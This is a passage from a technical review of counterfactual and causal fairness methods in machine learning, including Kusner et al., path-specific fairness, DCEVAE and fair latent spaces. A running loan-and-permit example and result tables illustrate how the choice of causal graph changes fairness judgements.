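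$$P(\hat{Y}_{S \leftarrow s}(U)=y \mid X=x, S=s) = P(\hat{Y}_{S \leftarrow s'}(U)=y \mid X=x, S=s)$$

for every prediction y and every other group s′. U stands for the background variables, which nothing in the graph causes. Computing the right-hand side requires structural equations, which give each variable as a function of its causes and the background variables. There are three steps:

1. Infer the person's background variables from their record.
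2. Intervene on S to give it the other value.
3. Recompute everything downstream of S, including the prediction.

A lender approves everyone with a permanent job and refuses everyone else, including an applicant who has neither a permit nor a permanent job. In the first graph, let R equal S except for the 20% of people with $N_S = 1$. This applicant's job status matches their permit status, so $N_S = 0$. With a permit, they would have had a permanent job and received the loan, so the refusal is unfair. In the second graph, changing S does not affect R. The applicant would still have been refused with a permit, so the decision is fair.

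| Approve applicants who | Parity gap | Counterfactually fair if S → R → Y | Counterfactually fair if S ← R → Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| have a permanent job | 0.60 | No | Yes |
| will repay | 0.36 | No | Yes |
| have the job status typical of their group | 0 | Yes | No |

The third rule is useless for predicting repayment, but it shows how much judgments of fairness can differ between the two graphs. Among rules that use only S and R, only those that treat all applicants alike are fair under both graphs.

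Kusner and colleagues prove that any prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that are not descendants of S. They acknowledge that this may seem too permissive when one of those variables causes S, so they recommend that the list of protected attributes normally include the causes of its members. If race is on the list, for example, the mother's race should be too. For the permits, following this advice would make job status a protected attribute as well, and the first two rules would then be unfair under both graphs.

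Omitting S from the inputs can also make a prediction less fair. In an example from the same paper, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer who uses only the car's colour will overcharge them. If the preference for red is X = S + U, where S is race and U is aggressiveness, an insurer who knows S can compute U = X − S and charge for aggressiveness alone.

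Kusner and colleagues applied the idea to data on 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. The prediction error was 0.873 with all the features and 0.894 without race and sex. A counterfactually fair version, which used only the part of the earlier grades and exam scores that race and sex did not predict, had an error of 0.918. Another version, with a single latent variable for a student's knowledge, had an error of 0.929. The last two sets of predictions are fair if the assumed equations are correct, which the experiment did not test.

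### Blocking some routes and allowing others

Counterfactual fairness treats every effect of S as unfair, which is sometimes too strict. In one set of admissions data, Berkeley accepted 45.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women. The difference arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, do not consider this effect of sex unfair. They require only that the decision be the same as it would have been if S had been different along the unfair causal paths.

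Their method corrects the variables on those routes. Suppose that discrimination lowers incomes in group 0 by 5 (in thousands), and that people in group 0 also prefer to borrow 2 less. The lender considers the first effect unfair and the second acceptable. With G = 1 for members of group 0, the equations are

$$\text{income} = 30 - 5G + e_1, \qquad \text{loan request} = 0.5 \times \text{income} - 2G + e_2.$$

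An applicant from group 0 earns 28 and asks for 13, so $e_1 = 3$ and $e_2 = 1$. Without the discrimination, the income would be 33 and the request would be 0.5 × 33 − 2 + 1 = 15.5. The lender uses these corrected values and removes any direct effect of S on the decision. The applicant's personal deviations $e_1$ and $e_2$ and the group's preference for smaller loans still affect the decision.

An earlier method by Nabi and Shpitser averages over all the variables on unfair routes, so it ignores the applicant's own income. On Adult, it reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%.

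The correction can fail if the equations are wrong. If the true effect of S on income is not linear, $e_1$ includes the part of the effect that the linear equation misses, so it depends on S. Chiappa and Gillam therefore replace each such term with a latent variable H, which a variational encoder infers, and penalise any difference between the groups' distributions of H. They measure this difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the groups' averages of many functions of H.

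On the Adult dataset, they treated the direct effect of sex on income and all effects through marital status as unfair. They switched on the penalty after 5,000 training steps.

| Training steps | Accuracy after correction | MMD for the marital-status variable (×10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 81.7% | 610.9 |
| 8,000 | 80.2% | 6.7 |
| 15,000 | 79.4% | 3.0 |
| 20,000 | 74.0% | 3.2 |

The correction removed most of the dependence and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. The last 5,000 training steps removed no more of the dependence but lowered the classifier's accuracy to that of a trivial one. On a smaller German credit dataset, the correction had not reduced accuracy by the end of training.

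The method thus requires independence only between S and the latent variables. Job status and repayment may still depend on S along the routes that the lender allows, and the choice of routes can change the result for an individual. In a similar admissions example, *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) keeps a woman's choice of department unchanged if the route from sex through department choice is fair, and replaces it with a corrected value if it is not.

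### Two kinds of background variable in DCEVAE

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder*, build the distinction between descendants and non-descendants into the latent code. Their model, DCEVAE, needs two lists of features instead of a complete causal graph. The list $x_d$ contains the features that S affects, and $x_r$ contains the rest. In one of their examples, a woman attended a women-only school. If she had been a man, her school would have been different but her birth year would not, so the school belongs in $x_d$ and the birth year in $x_r$.

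Each list has its own latent variable. The decoder produces $x_d$ from S and $u_d$, produces $x_r$ from $u_r$ alone, and predicts Y from S, $u_d$ and $u_r$. To generate a counterfactual, the model infers $u_d$ and $u_r$, flips S and decodes again, leaving $x_r$ unchanged.

Two earlier models used a single latent variable for everything. In CEVAE, this variable could absorb effects of S, which then remained after S was flipped. A modified version, mCEVAE, used an MMD penalty to make the variable independent of S, but this also removed information that was merely correlated with S. DCEVAE applies its penalty only to $u_d$:

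$$D_{KL}\big(q(S,u_r,u_d)\,\|\,q(S,u_r)\,q(u_d)\big) = I(u_d;\,S,u_r).$$

Kim and colleagues call this total correlation and estimate it by shuffling, as FactorVAE does. They shuffle $u_d$ between people but keep each person's S and $u_r$ together, so they do not penalize dependence between S and $u_r$.

For the loan applicants, what the code can record depends on which list includes job status. If the lender puts job status in $x_d$, $u_d$ has to be independent of S, so it could record $N_S$, for example, but not R. If the lender puts job status in $x_r$, $u_r$ can record R, even though R reveals which group 80% of applicants belong to. The data are the same in both cases, and the lender could not tell from training that it had chosen the wrong list.

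The model still assumes that $u_d$ is independent of S and $u_r$. A hidden common cause of S and a feature in $x_d$ would violate this assumption. Effects of features in $x_r$ on features in $x_d$, or the reverse, can also violate it. For Adult, $x_r$ contains race, age and native country, while $x_d$ contains all the other features, including marital status. Age affects marital status, but the model has no arrow between them. Information about age therefore has to enter $u_d$, but the penalty discourages this. Jang and Wang make this objection in general terms.

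The prior also pulls every group's $u_r$ towards the same distribution, which somewhat discourages the dependence between $u_r$ and S that the model was designed to allow.

On the Adult dataset, Kim and colleagues measured the total effect of sex, which is the change in the share of high earners when an intervention changes everyone's sex.

| | Total effect |
|---|---|
| Real data | 0.194 |
| CausalGAN, with the complete graph | 0.196 |
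| DCEVAE | 0.183 |
| mCEVAE | 0.148 |
| CEVAE | 0.095 |

DCEVAE came close without the complete graph. But the figure for the real data is almost the same as the difference between the proportions of men and women who are high earners, about 0.197, as expected if nothing in the graph causes sex. The test therefore mainly measures how well a model reproduces an observed difference. A harder test measured the effect within four groups defined by race and native country. The errors across those groups added up to 0.092 for DCEVAE, 0.137 for CausalGAN and 0.340 for CEVAE.

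The researchers changed whether people in CelebA images had a moustache and checked whether other attributes stayed the same. A classifier still recognised the person's sex in 78.9% of DCEVAE's images, a small improvement on the 76.5–77.0% for the other autoencoders. The classifier detected the intended moustache change in only 49.7% of the images, about what guessing would give on a balanced set.

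Later methods require less causal input or use a different penalty. *Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness* (2022) needs only a graph of broad concepts. One variant in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) again uses an MMD penalty to make a latent variable independent of S.

### Who supplies the graph?

Jang and Wang object that the knowledge needed to build such a graph is hard to acquire and often unavailable, and that the result can be hard to check. Errors in the graph produce implausible counterfactuals, such as a boy at a girls' school, which DCEVAE would generate if someone put the school in $x_r$.

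Whether their other example, a girl with a moustache, is a correct result depends on which variable the intervention changes. If it changes a man's sex, his moustache should disappear, because the moustache is a descendant of sex in the causal model. But adding a moustache to a woman should not change her sex, which is why Kim and colleagues present their pictures of women with moustaches as a success.

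Algorithms that learn causal graphs from data can disagree, so they do not settle which graph to use. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on the same features from the Adult dataset. Routes relevant to fairness were present, absent or unresolved depending on the algorithm. Even people who agree on the graph may disagree about whether a variable such as education is a legitimate qualification or a proxy for accumulated disadvantage. Better data could help with a missing variable or an uncertain arrow, but it may not resolve this disagreement.

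Agreement on the graph also leaves the counterfactuals open. Here are two equations for S → R that give the same data:

- Everyone's job status would change if their permit status changed. (This is the equation with $N_S$.)
- 20% of people have a permanent job with or without a permit, 20% have none either way, and 60% have one only with a permit.

The two equations disagree about an applicant who has a permanent job but no permit. The first implies that the applicant would lose the job if given a permit, which is absurd. The second implies that they would keep it. A trial that assigned permits at random could not decide between the equations, because it would reveal only one outcome for each person. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations are generally unfalsifiable, even with data from interventions, and want researchers to treat them as provisional conjectures.

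The choice of equation can also change how accurate a fair prediction can be. Suppose repayment responds to job status the same way job status responds to permits. Under the first equation, a counterfactually fair predictor is no better than chance, even if it is given all the background variables. Under the second, 32% of applicants would repay with or without a permit, 36% only with one, and 32% in neither case. These are the proportions of high, middle and low values in the earlier three-valued code. A fair predictor that could identify the three types of applicant would be right 82% of the time.

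Defenders of causal models reply that methods without a causal graph involve the same choices implicitly. Kusner and colleagues argue that anyone who claims to have extracted "fair" latent components relies on counterfactual assumptions. They add that making a latent variable independent of S after fitting the model is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that a causal framework at least makes the assumptions behind a notion of fairness explicit.

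The permit example supports this reply. An encoder that receives only the table must treat job status the same way under both graphs, but a counterfactually fair lender may use job status under only one of them. FADES and CAD-VAE (Ma and colleagues' model) need no graph, but someone still has to decide whether a classifier may use their shared part $z_R$.

However, demographic parity and equalized odds depend only on the joint distribution, so a lender who promises parity makes no claim about the effects of permits. The reply is therefore convincing against methods said to achieve counterfactual fairness or to produce edited faces that are counterfactuals, but not against methods said to achieve only parity.

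Several compromises require less causal knowledge. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) uses a template, the Standard Fairness Model, in which the user only sorts variables into mediators and confounders (common causes) and does not draw the arrows within each set. The template assumes no hidden confounding between the sets. It would save a lender much work on a long list of features, but the lender in the example does not know whether job status is a mediator or a common cause, which the template requires.

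Another option is to enforce approximate fairness under several competing models at once, as Kusner and colleagues suggest. With the two permit graphs, a rule that takes S and R as inputs would be exactly fair under both graphs only if its output did not depend on S or R.

Zanna and colleagues instead propose that organisations document the disagreement on "Causal Cards" and accept "unresolved" as a valid audit result. They warn that the finding that one particular graph contains no route from sex to salary can easily turn into the claim that sex has no effect on salary. Their proposal does not give the lender a decision rule, but it would prevent claims of counterfactual fairness that rest on an arbitrary choice of graph.

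### Adding latent causes to recorded data

In *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026) combine fairness with the question of when latent causes are identifiable. They start from justifiable fairness, a criterion that lets S influence a decision only through attributes that someone has declared admissible. In their loan example, wealth is admissible, but the ZIP code's role is unclear. It correlates with race, but it may also indicate that the only large factory in town is about to close, and blocking the ZIP code would discard that useful information.

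LatentPre adds a latent variable L for local economic conditions. L affects both the ZIP code and the risk of default but is independent of S. The method estimates L from the recorded data, then adjusts the dataset so that L can influence the outcome but the ZIP code cannot influence it directly.

L must be placed in the graph so that it is identifiable. Zheng and colleagues require only generic identifiability, which means that the data determine the model's parameters up to swapping the names of L's states, except in a negligible set of special cases. Swapping the names "growing town" and "declining town", for example, doesn't change the model's predictions.

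The independence of L and S is again an assumption. If most of the factory's workers belong to one ethnic group, the closure affects that group more, and the true local conditions depend on S. L can then represent only the part of those conditions that is unrelated to ethnicity. That may be the fair part to use, but it leaves out some of the economic risk.

*Causal Manifold Fairness* (2026) requires the local geometry of the latent space, including distances and curvature, to stay the same under interventions on S. This constrains how codes relate to one another, whereas counterfactual fairness constrains the prediction for each person.

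### Counterfactual explanations without a graph

*Constructing Fair Latent Space for Intersection of Fairness and Explainability* (Joo, Han and colleagues, AAAI 2025) uses counterfactual images to explain a classifier's decisions. The method leaves a trained diffusion autoencoder unchanged and attaches an invertible network that converts the autoencoder's code into two parts, $z_Y$ and $z_S$. Because the network is invertible, the method can alter one part, convert the result back and generate a new image.

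In the training objective, two terms make the coordinates within each part of the code uncorrelated and give them similar variances. A distance term brings together the $z_Y$ values of people with the same label and different S, and separates those of people with the same S and different labels. Another term pushes the whole code towards a standard Gaussian, and two classifiers predict Y from $z_Y$ and S from $z_S$.

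To explain why the classifier called a face unattractive, the researchers moved $z_Y$ in the direction that raises the attractiveness score and looked at the resulting images. With the original code, the faces also became more feminine. In a test with 1,000 generated images per step, the slope relating attractiveness and the gender ratio was 8.06 with the original code and 0.97 with the new one.

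The table shows results on CelebA with sex as S, before and after adding the network. The odds gap here is the sum of the gaps for the two labels.

| Target | Odds gap | Parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 33.4 → 5.9 | 51.2 → 25.5 | 78.1% → 75.2% |
| Young | 25.8 → 3.4 | 26.3 → 13.2 | 83.5% → 74.6% |
| Bushy eyebrows | 18.4 → 1.6 | 15.2 → 6.7 | 89.4% → 78.2% |

Worst-group accuracy rose for all three targets, and for eyebrows it rose from 24.2% to 76.0%. The overall losses are consistent with a proof in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) that removing sensitive information cannot be both effective and harmless when the test data have the same distribution as the training data.

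This method also assumes independence, because its Gaussian term pushes $z_Y$ and $z_S$ towards independence even if attractiveness labels depend on sex. Adding this term last reduced the odds gap for attractiveness from 14.8 to 5.9 and accuracy from 78.5% to 75.2%, so it accounted for much of the improvement in fairness and nearly all of the drop in accuracy.

These images are useful for auditing the classifier because they show what it responds to, but they do not show how a person would have looked with a different sex. Without a causal graph, changing $z_S$ alters whatever features the network has stored there, whether sex causes them or only correlates with them.

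### Fair to each person but not between groups

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* that this distinction matters in practice. Earlier work on tabular personal data had suggested that counterfactual fairness also brings group fairness. That is plausible if S is recorded sex or race, which the other variables do not cause. In a photograph, though, S consists of visible traits, and another attribute G, such as hair length, may correlate with those traits without being caused by them.

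The second permit graph has the same structure, with job status as G. A lender who approves everyone with a permanent job is counterfactually fair under that graph. But the lender approves 94% of the repayers in group 1 and only 50% of those in group 0, so the rule violates equalized odds by 0.44.

To test image classifiers, Jung and colleagues used an editing model to change the sex-related features of faces from two collections, CelebA and LFW. Human annotators discarded unsuccessful edits, leaving 230 images from CelebA and 144 from LFW. The counterfactual gap in the table is the share of CelebA faces whose blond hair prediction changed after the edit. The last column gives the share of predictions that changed when they edited only hair length.

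| Training | Accuracy | Counterfactual gap | Odds gap | Changed with hair length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 15.3% |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.1% | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 20.4% |
| CKD | 93.1% | 4.4% | 13.2 points | 10.9% |

Counterfactual pairing trains the network to give an original face and its edited version similar codes. It reduced the counterfactual gap by three quarters but slightly increased the odds gap. Jung and colleagues suggest that the network relies more on hair length when it can no longer use sex as a shortcut, and the last column supports this.

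They also prove that the odds gap of a counterfactually fair classifier cannot exceed a measure of its sensitivity to G, though a sensitive classifier can still have a small gap. The proof assumes that no open path connects S and Y in the graph, but Jang and Wang describe hair colour as a target known to be biased by gender.

The remedy, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CKD), averages an ordinary teacher network's codes for the original and edited faces and trains a new network to reproduce that average for both. The new network learns to ignore the edit while keeping the teacher's lower reliance on hair length. In a synthetic test with two kinds of image noise as S and G, CKD reduced the odds gap from 27.5 to 7.3 points, while counterfactual pairing increased it to 33.2.

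The CelebA result depends on the judgement that hair length is not an effect of sex. If social norms about men's and women's hair count as effects of sex, a counterfactual image should also change the hair, and a classifier that relies on hair length could fail the counterfactual test too.
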